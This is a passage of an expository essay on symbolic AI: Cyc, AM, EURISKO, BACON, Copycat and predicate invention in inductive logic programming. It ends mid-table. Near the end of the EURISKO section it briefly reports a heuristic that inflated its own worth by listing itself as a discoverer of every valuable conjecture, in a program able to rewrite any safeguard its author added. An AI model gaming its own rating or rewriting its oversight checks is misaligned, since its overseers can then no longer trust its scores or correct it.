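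Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how staff at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, found knowledge to write down. The staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If we change "head" to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A reader therefore needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff would generalise the first fact to "animals have heads", then add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it.

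From such rules Cyc can work out everyday conclusions. Suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step, and we ask whether that person is smiling:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. People who see an event know who did what, and a first step is a significant accomplishment. So the person knows that the daughter has accomplished something significant.
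3. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and happy people smile. So the person is smiling.

Each rule has exceptions, so this is an argument and not a proof. Cyc can display the whole chain to anyone who asks why.

By 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written statements, which had taken about 2,000 person-years. The number would have been higher without general rules. For example, Cyc needed to know that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. A separate rule for each pair would have meant on the order of a hundred million rules. The team instead pointed Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc can answer trillions of trillions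 of questions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. Cyc is therefore open-ended in its conclusions, but in their account its vocabulary grew as staff needed new terms for the axioms they wrote.

Cyc's builders chose a very expressive logic so that Cyc could represent, for example, what one country hopes another believes about a third. A general theorem prover could in principle work on any statement in this language, and Cyc used one when its other methods failed. The prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row. In about 2013 the team quietly turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

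Cyc instead reasons with more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them stores every consequence of relations like "is located in" ahead of time, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often turned the answer into a new reasoner. So people supplied much of the guidance for Cyc's search as well as its vocabulary and axioms.

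Lenat and Marcus say that searching for a single representation with a fast, general method of reasoning is a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist. They also acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow or shallow, and that Cyc handles English less well than a chatbot.

Lenat died in 2023, and Cycorp continues as a business. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that have turned to Cyc for help. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid used Cyc to help the clinic find suitable patients for clinical studies and to show the reasoning behind each choice. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with now-widespread techniques for representing context and organising hierarchies.

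Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, is much harsher. Liu puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence or ever began to learn as Lenat predicted. In Liu's account, Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses need only standard methods that other companies also sell.

Because Cycorp kept the system closed, outsiders can't tell how much of the failure was due to the idea and how much to the company's execution. But nobody has tested the idea on a larger scale, and after four decades of work Cyc still could not take over from its authors. Language models have meanwhile acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes.

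### Is reasoning mostly deduction?

McDermott had predicted some of this trouble. He spent years trying to express common sense in logic before turning against the approach in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The approach's supporters, the logicists, held that an intelligent program needs a lot of knowledge, and that people should write this knowledge down before deciding how the program will use it. They expected that a significant part of the program's thinking would then be deduction. McDermott replied that "very few interesting inferences are deductions".

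Someone who finds an empty soda cup may infer how it got there, but other explanations remain possible, so the evidence does not prove the conclusion. People don't usually prove that their plans will work, either. If deduction plays only a small part in thinking, then what follows from a list of axioms is only a small part of what a program should conclude, so the list is hard to judge on its own. McDermott thought researchers would have to start by writing programs.

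In his notes, McCarthy agreed that the inference about the cup involves something besides deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, because no formalism was general enough, and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. He was willing to continue because he considered logic "the only game in town". That was a reasonable view in 1986, but language models now answer everyday questions without explicit axioms.

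Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, accepted McDermott's main point because beliefs alone do not determine which inferences are worth making. Two agents with the same beliefs can be intelligent or stupid, depending on what they are trying to achieve. But Doyle thought researchers should still write down a machine's beliefs before programming it, along with its preferences and plans. He saw an obstacle in that most known formal concepts were inadequate for describing minds, and he wanted people to search for better ones by mathematical analysis.

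Bobrow and Stefik (1987) argued in *Searching Beyond Reason* that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound, but that researchers should not expect it to find that line. Cyc's later history supports this view, since its builders kept the logical language but switched off the general prover.

In a draft reply, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) raised a different problem, the contradictions in real knowledge. One engineer's theory may imply that a nuclear power station is safe on a certain date, while another's implies that it is not. Deduction works well within each theory but cannot resolve the conflict between them, which Hewitt thought required debate and negotiation.

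Cyc deals with contradictions by dividing its knowledge into about 10,000 named contexts, so Jedi can exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. When arguments conflict, it uses rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc chooses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. But choosing the more specific argument will not settle a dispute between two detailed theories of a power station.

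### Who divides up the world?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a more basic objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that Cyc's developers assumed a world already divided into objects, properties and relations, which a machine only had to represent. To write Lenat's example of the peanut butter and the table, for instance, someone first had to treat peanut butter as a substance and a table as a single object. Other cases are less clear. A ridge with three summits may be one mountain to a geologist and three to a climber. If finding a useful way to divide things up is a large part of intelligence, Cyc's developers had done that part for the machine.

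A defender could answer that Cyc's contexts let it keep the geologist's division and the climber's side by side. This would help it reason with both, but somebody would still have to write each one. Smith's objection therefore seems right about where Cyc's concepts came from, although a machine can do plenty of useful reasoning with concepts that people chose for it.

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks how a machine's symbols could be about anything without people reading meanings into them. He compares the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Adding axioms to a knowledge base is like adding entries to that dictionary, which is why the family axioms could also be true of numbers.

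Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to categories that a machine learns to recognise through its senses. The machine would learn these first categories rather than get them from axioms, and could then build other concepts from them. For example, a machine that can recognise horses and stripes could be told that a zebra is a striped horse, and then identify a zebra the first time it saw one.

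How much grounding matters depends on what the machine is for. Users of a program that answers typed questions can connect the word "mother" with mothers themselves, but a robot that has to fetch a cup must connect the word "cup" with cups on its own.

### Logic beside language models

Defenders of explicit logic now mostly recommend combining it with a language model. Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy general AI will need both. They suggest that a system like Cyc could check a language model's claims, draw further conclusions from them and explain the reasoning. It could also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training, including ones people rarely write down, such as "people believe cats can breathe". The language model would translate English into logic.

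Cycorp had tried parts of this. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation looked almost right but had the date touching the object. A project with the Cleveland Clinic shows what Cyc could add to a statistical method. Researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them unreliable, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. For one case of early osteoporosis, the chain ran from the mutation through a gene, a protein and a series of reactions to a fault in how the body breaks down bone. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check against the records.

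Parts of Lenat and Marcus's case against language models are out of date. They report that ChatGPT could not tell whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, and they describe such models as remembering more than inferring, which is hard to reconcile with the open conjectures that AI systems have since proved. Their argument about explanation holds up better. A language model can give a convincing reason for an answer even if that reason did not produce it, whereas a derivation contains every premise it depends on, and anyone can check its steps, as proof assistants already do in mathematics.

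In everyday reasoning, the premises are the weak point. If a chain of reasoning uses ten rules that each hold 95% of the time, independently, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time. Lenat and Marcus recognise that long chains can lead to errors, and suggest being suspicious when Cyc reaches a conclusion that has few or no instances in human writing.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues that language models are still untrustworthy and brittle. It describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and instead proposes a smaller reasoner called s(CASP), which works backwards from a question through rules and their exceptions. The paper's applications, which include a chatbot, show that combining a language model with s(CASP) can work and that the combined system can explain its answers. They are weaker evidence that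 it is more reliable than the best current language models alone.

Joining the two could also change where a logical system gets its vocabulary. Lenat and Marcus mention that a language model might produce a sentence containing an English word that Cyc lacks. Cyc could then acquire the word without waiting for a staff member to think of it, but would still need axioms for the word before it could reason with it.

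## When early programs made discoveries, whose concepts were they?

Eight years before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that added concepts to its own vocabulary, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM began with sets and lists but no numbers, and went on to define addition, multiplication and the primes. Researchers argued for a decade about how much AM had contributed to these concepts, which it appeared to have formed by itself. The answer depends on details of its code.

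### How AM worked

AM defined concepts, looked for examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it could not prove anything. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) lists 115 starting concepts, such as union, deletion and equality. Each was a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots were empty. Filling a slot often produced a new concept, which got its own record if AM rated it highly enough.

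About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. When AM had found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added the task of generalising it, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. AM kept an agenda of such tasks, rated each by the reasons attached to it, and always worked on the highest-rated one. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, reports that AM defined about 300 new concepts in a couple of hours, half of them well known to mathematicians.

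Lenat also had AM alternate between its best task and a random one. This slowed it down by only a factor of two, but observers no longer found it believable as a rational researcher. Some of AM's apparent intelligence therefore came from the order in which it did its tasks.

### From equal sets to prime numbers

AM reached numbers in four steps:

1. It tested random pairs of sets for equality. Hardly any were equal, so the heuristic about rare examples led it to generalise equality.
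2. The starting procedure for equality takes an element from the first set, checks that the second set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats. The sets are equal if they run out together. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that AM produced a version without the check, which removes any element from each set. Under this version {a, b, c} matches {x, y, z}, because it tests only whether two sets have the same size.
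3. AM then applied an operation called CANONIZE to the two tests. CANONIZE looks for a function f such that x and y pass the looser test exactly when f(x) and f(y) pass the stricter one. It found a function that replaces every element with the symbol T. Any two collections of three things both become T, T, T, so they are now equal.
4. The results were bags, which are collections that ignore order but can contain the same item more than once. AM had a new concept, "Bags-of-Ts", and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

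Other heuristics then restricted the old operations on bags to this new concept. Combining T, T with T, T, T gives five Ts, so the combining operation is now addition. In one run AM defined multiplication in four ways, including as repeated addition.

Reversing multiplication gave AM the divisors of a number, and another heuristic led it to look at extreme cases. In a printed trace, AM found no numbers without divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were squares, such as 49, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised its rating of both groups. The user then told AM to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

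AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It never reached fractions or mastered remainders or exponents, and its progress in number theory stopped.

### A step that worked only once

Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who rebuilt parts of AM, examined how it had made the step to numbers. AM's best results all came after that step. Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems* that AM used CANONIZE, the operation behind the step, only once and could not have used it again.

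Lenat had described CANONIZE as a general operation, and in principle it could apply whenever a relation sorts things into groups of equivalents. For example, it might have sorted numbers by their remainder on division by 12, as a clock does. But the code recognised only a handful of groupings, which came from simple changes to a list, such as rearranging, adding, deleting or altering its elements. A bag of identical Ts no longer had the kind of structure the code needed, so CANONIZE could not be applied to its own result.

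Haase also objects that CANONIZE did not produce the concept of a number. T, T, T is one particular bag, and AM had no concept of the class of all collections with three members. Haase says Lenat connected the two when he named the result "Numbers".

Lenat had supplied other parts of the step too. The thesis lists bags and CANONIZE among AM's starting concepts. In 1983, Lenat conceded in *EURISKO* that AM's discovery of arithmetic has little significance, because AM already had the bag, which is the natural way to represent what arithmetic operates on.

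Haase admits that his objection about the name could seem merely philosophical. If we rename "Numbers" as G1073, combining two Ts with three still gives five, and the concept that Lenat called "Primes" still picks out 2, 3, 5 and 7. AM therefore had at least a good part of the pattern of relations that makes up elementary arithmetic. The name connected that pattern with counting sheep and days, and with everything else readers know about numbers. The objection about the code is more serious, because it explains why AM could not repeat its most important step.

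### The closure condition

Haase concluded from this failure that the concepts a program forms must be usable as inputs to the process that formed them. He calls this general requirement closure.

Suppose a program has ten concepts and one way of combining any two of them. It can define 45 new concepts, and then it must stop unless it can combine the new ones too. If it can, it now has 55 concepts and 1,485 possible pairs, and the number keeps growing. A program that fails the closure condition therefore cannot be open-ended in the stronger sense. The condition also applies to today's logic-based learners that invent predicates, if one invented predicate is to help define another.

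One of AM's other heuristics does meet the condition. If some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of a second, the heuristic defines a new concept for the overlap. The overlap is an ordinary concept, so the same heuristic can later compare it with a third.

Haase designed his own program, Cyrano, to meet the condition throughout. It replaces CANONIZE with an operation that maps each list to the class of all lists of the same size, so "three" becomes a class with its own definition. Operations on lists carry over to the classes. Joining a list of two to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. Because the classes are concepts like any others, Cyrano could in principle group them again to get clock arithmetic, or pair them to get fractions.

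Cyrano was unfinished when Haase described it. Haase (1986) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that an early version had reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. A year later, he admitted that the program had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among the huge number of possible new concepts. Closure is necessary for open-ended reasoning but far from sufficient, because a program can achieve it by endlessly combining concepts to no purpose, just as a logical system can keep joining a statement to copies of itself.

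### Wishful names

Drew McDermott proposed the renaming test in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, published in the year of Lenat's thesis. He complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their code does. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. If the loop were called G0034, the programmer would have to convince somebody that it implements part of understanding. McDermott thought that the name of the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote after the Logic Theorist, had caused needless excitement, and he suggested calling it "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

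AM and its successor contained large blocks of code for naming new concepts, but this code mostly combined old names. Lenat says that the programs often prompted a person for a more evocative name. Haase defends the word "concepts" by saying that researchers on discovery do not believe their programs have concepts in the broadest sense. They use the word as a loose description of the task and leave the mechanism for later. That is reasonable among people who have read the code, but others may take the word literally.

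Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* adds a stricter test, which is whether one could regenerate a piece of knowledge if it were deleted. Applied to AM, the test separates what the program could build from what Lenat had to supply. AM could regenerate the primes, which it could reach by more than one route, and numbers, as long as it kept the equal-size test, the bag and CANONIZE. But it could not regenerate CANONIZE itself, because it could not write new heuristics or operations of that kind.

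### Why AM worked and why it stopped

Outsiders found it hard to determine which parts of AM were responsible for its discoveries. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of a wider problem, that AI researchers build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They judged AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat accepted that parts of his thesis were sloppy but defended his account of how the program chose its tasks.

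The obscurity matters because a heuristic can contain the discovery it is supposed to lead to. Lenat knew this, and wrote that he had considered it unfair to include guidance that could help in only one situation. He gave good examples of heuristics that met this standard, such as the one about extreme cases, but according to Haase's analysis, CANONIZE did not meet it.

Lenat's own explanation of AM's success was less flattering than his first reports. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced it to a close match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which AM's concepts were written. AM had been making small changes to short Lisp programs. For instance, its definition of a set of sets was roughly "x is a set, and every element of x is a set". Replacing "set" with "list" gives "x is a list, and every element of x is a list", which also defines a sensible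 concept. AM then searched for examples of whatever the new code happened to define.

Lisp grew out of mathematical work on functions, so useful mathematical concepts tend to have short definitions in it. A program that makes small random changes to Lisp definitions will therefore often find these concepts. The choice of language acted as an inductive bias, much as the choice of universal machine does in Solomonoff's method, because it made some concepts easy to reach before AM had looked at any examples.

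This also explains why AM made fewer useful discoveries as it ran. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and small changes to code that long rarely produce anything useful. AM was also still using the heuristics that Lenat had written for sets.

Haase accepts this explanation but calls it incomplete. By his count, multiplication was one change away from AM's starting definitions and the divisors of a number were five away, so an exhaustive search would have found both. But it would also have produced many other definitions, with nothing to mark these two as interesting. On this account, AM's contribution was to select concepts, and it could select well because each concept changed what it examined next.

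Nobody settled the matter by experiment. Dietterich, a computer scientist, complained in 1987 that AM was a methodological failure because researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. The complaint is a little harsh, since Lenat and Haase both built successors, but these differed from AM in so many ways that they were a poor test of which part of it mattered.

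### EURISKO

Lenat thought at first that AM had stopped because it could not discover new heuristics. His next program, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that could examine and modify one another. The early results were terrible because small changes usually ruined a heuristic, whose "if" and "then" parts were often more than a page of code long. Over six years Lenat split these parts into dozens of specialised slots, which shrank the typical piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics.

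EURISKO could also add new kinds of slot. When it was designing computer chips, the slot called "Parts" filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic was to split any slot that became so crowded, so EURISKO replaced "Parts" with separate slots for gates, doped regions and other components. This extended the vocabulary it used to describe everything else in chip design.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game. Players had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under rules that filled several books. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, types of damage and the game itself, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and looked for general rules that explained why one had won.

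The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 big ships. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO's fleet would lose about 15 ships and the opponent about five. After a few more exchanges, the opponent had no ships left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different design.

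One of EURISKO's discoveries began by accident. In a simulated battle, the only ship left on one side was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. EURISKO turned this into a rule to include one such ship in every fleet, and then searched for a ship that could destroy it. The idea of an unhittable ship counts as a concept by a reasonable standard, because EURISKO reused it in further reasoning. Nobody had given EURISKO that idea, though people had supplied the terms for size, agility and weapons from which it was built.

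Lenat steered the process. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. This division is hard to check because it depends on his own account of what he removed.

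EURISKO did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, but it had found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, judges the results of AM and EURISKO significant, though possibly "mildly exaggerated", and is surprised that later researchers rarely reused the idea of self-modifying heuristics. He guesses that they had no access to the code and that the design was too complex to copy quickly.

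### BACON and the choice of variables

Other programs looked for laws in measurements. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described a series of them, called BACON, in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. The simplest version relied on three rules:

- If a quantity is constant, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.

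The table applies these rules to three imaginary planets, where D is a planet's distance from its sun and P is the time it takes to orbit.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

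D²/P and D³/P² were not in the data, but they are only combinations of D and P, which the programmers had chosen. A later version, BACON.4, went further by assigning numbers to objects. Suppose that three wires carry currents of 2, 4 and 6 when connected to one battery, and 3, 6 and 9 when connected to another. BACON.4 could label the wires 2, 4 and 6, and then find that the second battery's currents are always 1.5 times the label. The label reflects how well each wire conducts, which nobody had measured or put in the data. Even so, people had decided that the program should compare batteries, wires and currents, and had left out the colour of the wires and the day of the week.

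### Who did the hard part?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that researchers who write such descriptions by hand have already done the hardest part of the program's job. Their paper, *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, notes that Kepler needed thirteen years to find his law. He would almost certainly have found it sooner if he had started with two short columns headed "distance" and "period". He had to work out which quantities to relate, and had earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting the five regular solids inside one another.

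An experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon supports this point, although they ran it to compare people with BACON. They gave 14 people the two columns of figures without saying what the figures were, and four found Kepler's law. So once somebody has chosen the columns, finding the law takes some skill with numbers but not Kepler's talent.

The critics made the same objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. In one example, SME matches the solar system with an atom. Its input states that the sun attracts the planets and is more massive than they are, and that the planets revolve around it. The input contains similar statements about the nucleus and the electrons, so the program only has to line them up. The first physicist to see the analogy had to pick out these facts from everything else known about suns and atoms.

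Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues replied to critics of SME in 1998. They argued that comparing descriptions is a general process that researchers can study separately from the process that builds them. The two processes can still work together, and the four researchers had connected SME to programs that construct or revise descriptions. They also objected that the critics' alternative worked only in a tiny artificial world.

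That alternative was Copycat, which Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter designed to build its descriptions as it looked for an analogy. It solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because the last letter moves forward by one. A harder case is mrrjjj. One answer is mrrkkk, which treats jjj as a single letter. But the groups have lengths of one, two and three, so one can also increase the last length by one and answer mrrjjjj. To find this answer, a solver has to switch from describing the string by its letters to describing it by the lengths of its groups. Copycat can make that switch while it is working, without being told beforehand which description to use.

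Mitchell and Hofstadter supplied the concepts that Copycat chooses from, such as "successor", "group", "length" and "opposite". Copycat can make a concept more or less prominent during a puzzle, but it cannot add one, and it remembers nothing from one puzzle to the next. The reply is therefore right that Copycat also depends on a vocabulary that people made. The critics are right that choosing a description is a large part of the work, and Copycat showed that a program could do some of it. Neither side had a program that could also create the vocabulary.

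### What the designers kept

A designer can supply these programs with the same four things as a reasoning machine, although they mostly had definitions and data instead of the axioms that the Logic Theorist had. Cyrano had too few results by 1987 to include here.

| Program | Vocabulary | Starting facts | Guidance | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | People supplied 115 concepts; AM defined about 300 more | People | People | People wrote the ratings, and Lenat picked out the results |
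| EURISKO | People supplied the basic terms; EURISKO added concepts and kinds of slot | People wrote the game's rules; EURISKO added simulated results | Both, with Lenat removing bad heuristics | People, through ratings, battles and Lenat's rewards |
| BACON | People chose the variables; BACON combined them and added some properties | People | People | People: a law is something constant |
| Copycat | People | People | People, with some random choices | People |

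The programs contributed mainly new vocabulary. AM and EURISKO formed real concepts in the sense that they could reuse many of them, but people had chosen all the initial terms and the ways of combining them. Only EURISKO added much to the rules that guided its search.

EURISKO also had some access to its own standard. One of its first new heuristics quickly reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, but he eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could modify any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he solved the problem by putting a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

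## How does a logic-based learner invent a predicate?

AM had no fixed task, so Lenat had to judge for himself whether each new concept was useful. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, makes this easier to judge because the learner has a set of examples to explain. A designer supplies three things:

- positive examples, which are facts that the learner's rules should imply
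- negative examples, which the rules should not imply
- background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules that the learner can use.

The learner searches for a logic program, which is a set of rules such as "grandmother(x, z) if mother(x, y) and father(y, z)". The program and the background knowledge should together imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić explain that such learners usually treat anything they cannot derive as false. The designer also has to restrict the form of the rules, or there would be infinitely many programs to search.

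Most ILP systems build their rules only from the predicates in the examples and the background knowledge. Predicate invention means introducing a property or relation found in neither.

### A search that arrives at "parent"

Suppose that a learner has to find rules for "grandparent", and its background knowledge contains six facts:

- mother(Ruth, Tom) and father(Sam, Tom)
- mother(Ada, Nell) and father(Ben, Nell)
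- mother(Nell, Ivy) and father(Tom, Ivy).

The positive examples are that Ruth, Sam, Ada and Ben are grandparents of Ivy. The negative examples are the false statements that Ruth is a grandparent of Tom and that Tom and Nell are grandparents of Ivy. The learner tries short programs before long ones, measuring length in literals and counting each use of a relation as one literal.

1. It tries "grandparent(x, y) if mother(x, y)". This implies that Ruth is Tom's grandparent, which is a negative example. Adding more rules can't remove the mistake, so the learner rules out every program that contains this rule.
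2. It tries "grandparent(x, z) if mother(x, y) and mother(y, z)". This correctly implies that Ada is Ivy's grandparent but misses the other three. Adding conditions would only make the rule narrower, so the learner rules out narrower versions. It can still use the rule as part of a larger program.
3. It finds that the other three combinations of "mother" and "father" each cover one more grandparent. The four rules together would solve the problem, but they take 12 literals.

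A learner that can invent predicates finds a solution before it reaches programs of that length. It adds a new symbol, inv, which it can both define and use, and at seven literals it generates this program:

- grandparent(x, z) if inv(x, y) and inv(y, z).
- inv(x, y) if mother(x, y).
- inv(x, y) if father(x, y).

The program implies all four positive examples and no negative ones, so the search ends. A reader will recognise inv as "parent", although the learner had neither a name for that relation nor any examples of it. The symbol already has the kind of machine-generated label that McDermott recommended, so any meaning it has must come from the rules. An equally short program would work if inv(x, y) meant that x is a child of y, so the examples give no reason to prefer "parent" to "child".

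The new predicate can also change what the learner predicts, just as the choice between "green" and "grue" can. Suppose we leave Ben out of the positive examples. Without invention, the shortest program has three rules, one each for Ruth, Sam and Ada, and does not imply that Ben is a grandparent. With invention, the shortest program is still the one with seven literals, which does imply it.

### Rule templates

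Researchers have tried to automate predicate invention since the 1980s, at first with little success. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, put this down partly to searches that left too much open. It was unclear, for instance, how many arguments a new predicate should have. ("Mother" has two arguments, because it relates two people.)

Metagol, an ILP system from the 2010s, narrows the search with rule templates that its user supplies. The most important is the chain template:

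P(x, z) if Q(x, y) and R(y, z).

Metagol looks for predicates to put in place of P, Q and R. Suppose that it has to learn how to remove the first four letters of a word, and it knows only the relation "tail", which links a word to the same word without its first letter. The template allows just two conditions, so no single rule built from "tail" is enough. Metagol can solve the problem by inventing a predicate for removing two letters and using it twice:

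- drop4(x, z) if inv(x, y) and inv(y, z).
- inv(x, z) if tail(x, y) and tail(y, z).

The template determines when to invent a predicate and how many arguments it has, but the user has to anticipate the form of the solution. Metagol could not invent "parent" with the chain template alone, because it also needs a template for rules with one condition, "P(x, y) if Q(x, y)". If the templates are inadequate, Metagol can't learn any solution.

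### Learning from failed programs

A system called Popper does not use templates. It repeatedly generates a program, tests it on the examples and uses any failure to rule out other programs, much as in the search for "grandparent". *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* introduced POPPI, which adds predicate invention to this cycle. The user limits how many variables, literals and rules a program can have. If a program can have n rules, POPPI allows up to n − 1 invented predicates. It works out what types of thing each invented predicate relates by looking at how the rules use it.

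In one experiment, a robot could move only one step to the right at a time, and the systems had to learn a plan for moving exactly k steps, with k as high as 24. For 16 steps, POPPI can define the predicate inv as four steps and use it four times, which takes 10 literals instead of 17. POPPI learned much faster than Popper on this task and on the similar task of finding the kth item of a list.

Some of this advantage came from the set-up. Popper could use at most five conditions in a rule, so it could not express the longer plans, and the experimenters recorded its time as the two-minute maximum. They report that raising the limit to 24 conditions did not produce a solution in time either. The results therefore show that invention helps a great deal on tasks designed to need it, but they do not show how often ordinary tasks need it.

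The experimenters also measured how much trying to invent predicates slows learning on ten programming puzzles that don't need invention. POPPI usually took longer than Popper because it had more programs to search. It took 91 seconds to learn to find a duplicate in a list, compared with Popper's 48, and 25 seconds to learn to compute a list's length, compared with Popper's 16. Both systems were at least 98% accurate on every puzzle.

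POPPI wastes some time testing equivalent programs. Suppose it needs a program that moves a robot eight steps to the right, and it defines inv as two steps to the right. It may try "inv, right, right", find that this moves the robot only four steps, and then try "right, inv, right", which does the same.

### Compression and libraries

A new predicate can be worth defining even if no single task justifies it. Suppose a knowledge base describes the parents of people's teachers. This takes two rules and six literals using "mother" and "father", or one rule and three literals using "parent". Defining "parent" takes another four literals, which brings the total to seven, so the predicate is not yet worth defining. If the knowledge base also describes the parents of people's doctors, the total is 12 literals without "parent" and 10 with it.

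Knorf, a system described by Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020) in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, applies this reasoning to a learner's whole knowledge base, looking for new predicates that would make it smaller and less repetitive. In experiments on building Lego structures and transforming text, learning from the compressed knowledge improved accuracy by up to four times and cut learning times by up to half. Knorf finds candidate definitions by going through subsets of the conditions in existing rules. The number of subsets can be huge, and *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation* (2024) reports that Knorf has many problems with larger programs.

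A learner can also build up its vocabulary from task to task. In 2014 Dianhuan Lin and colleagues gave 17 text-transformation tasks to a version of Metagol. It first looked for tasks that it could solve with one rule, then with two, and so on. After each success it added the solution to its background knowledge, including any predicates it had invented. It solved three tasks that it could not solve when it worked on each task separately. One solution used a second, which used a third, which used a fourth. The system met Haase's closure condition, since each invented predicate could help to define the next.

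In program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, researchers call this library learning. DreamCoder, a well-known example by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, alternates between solving tasks and compressing the solutions into a library of new functions. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. In one set of experiments, people chose the tasks and supplied basic operations on lists, from which DreamCoder built a function that finds the nth largest number in a list. It then used that function to sort lists.

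### Unseen objects and hidden states

The methods so far depend on examples of a target relation or on knowledge that the learner already has. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Apperception Engine, which has no target relation. It receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that would produce them. A theory consists of starting facts, rules about what happens next, and constraints on what can be true together.

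In one example there are two sensors, a and b, and some of their readings are missing:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

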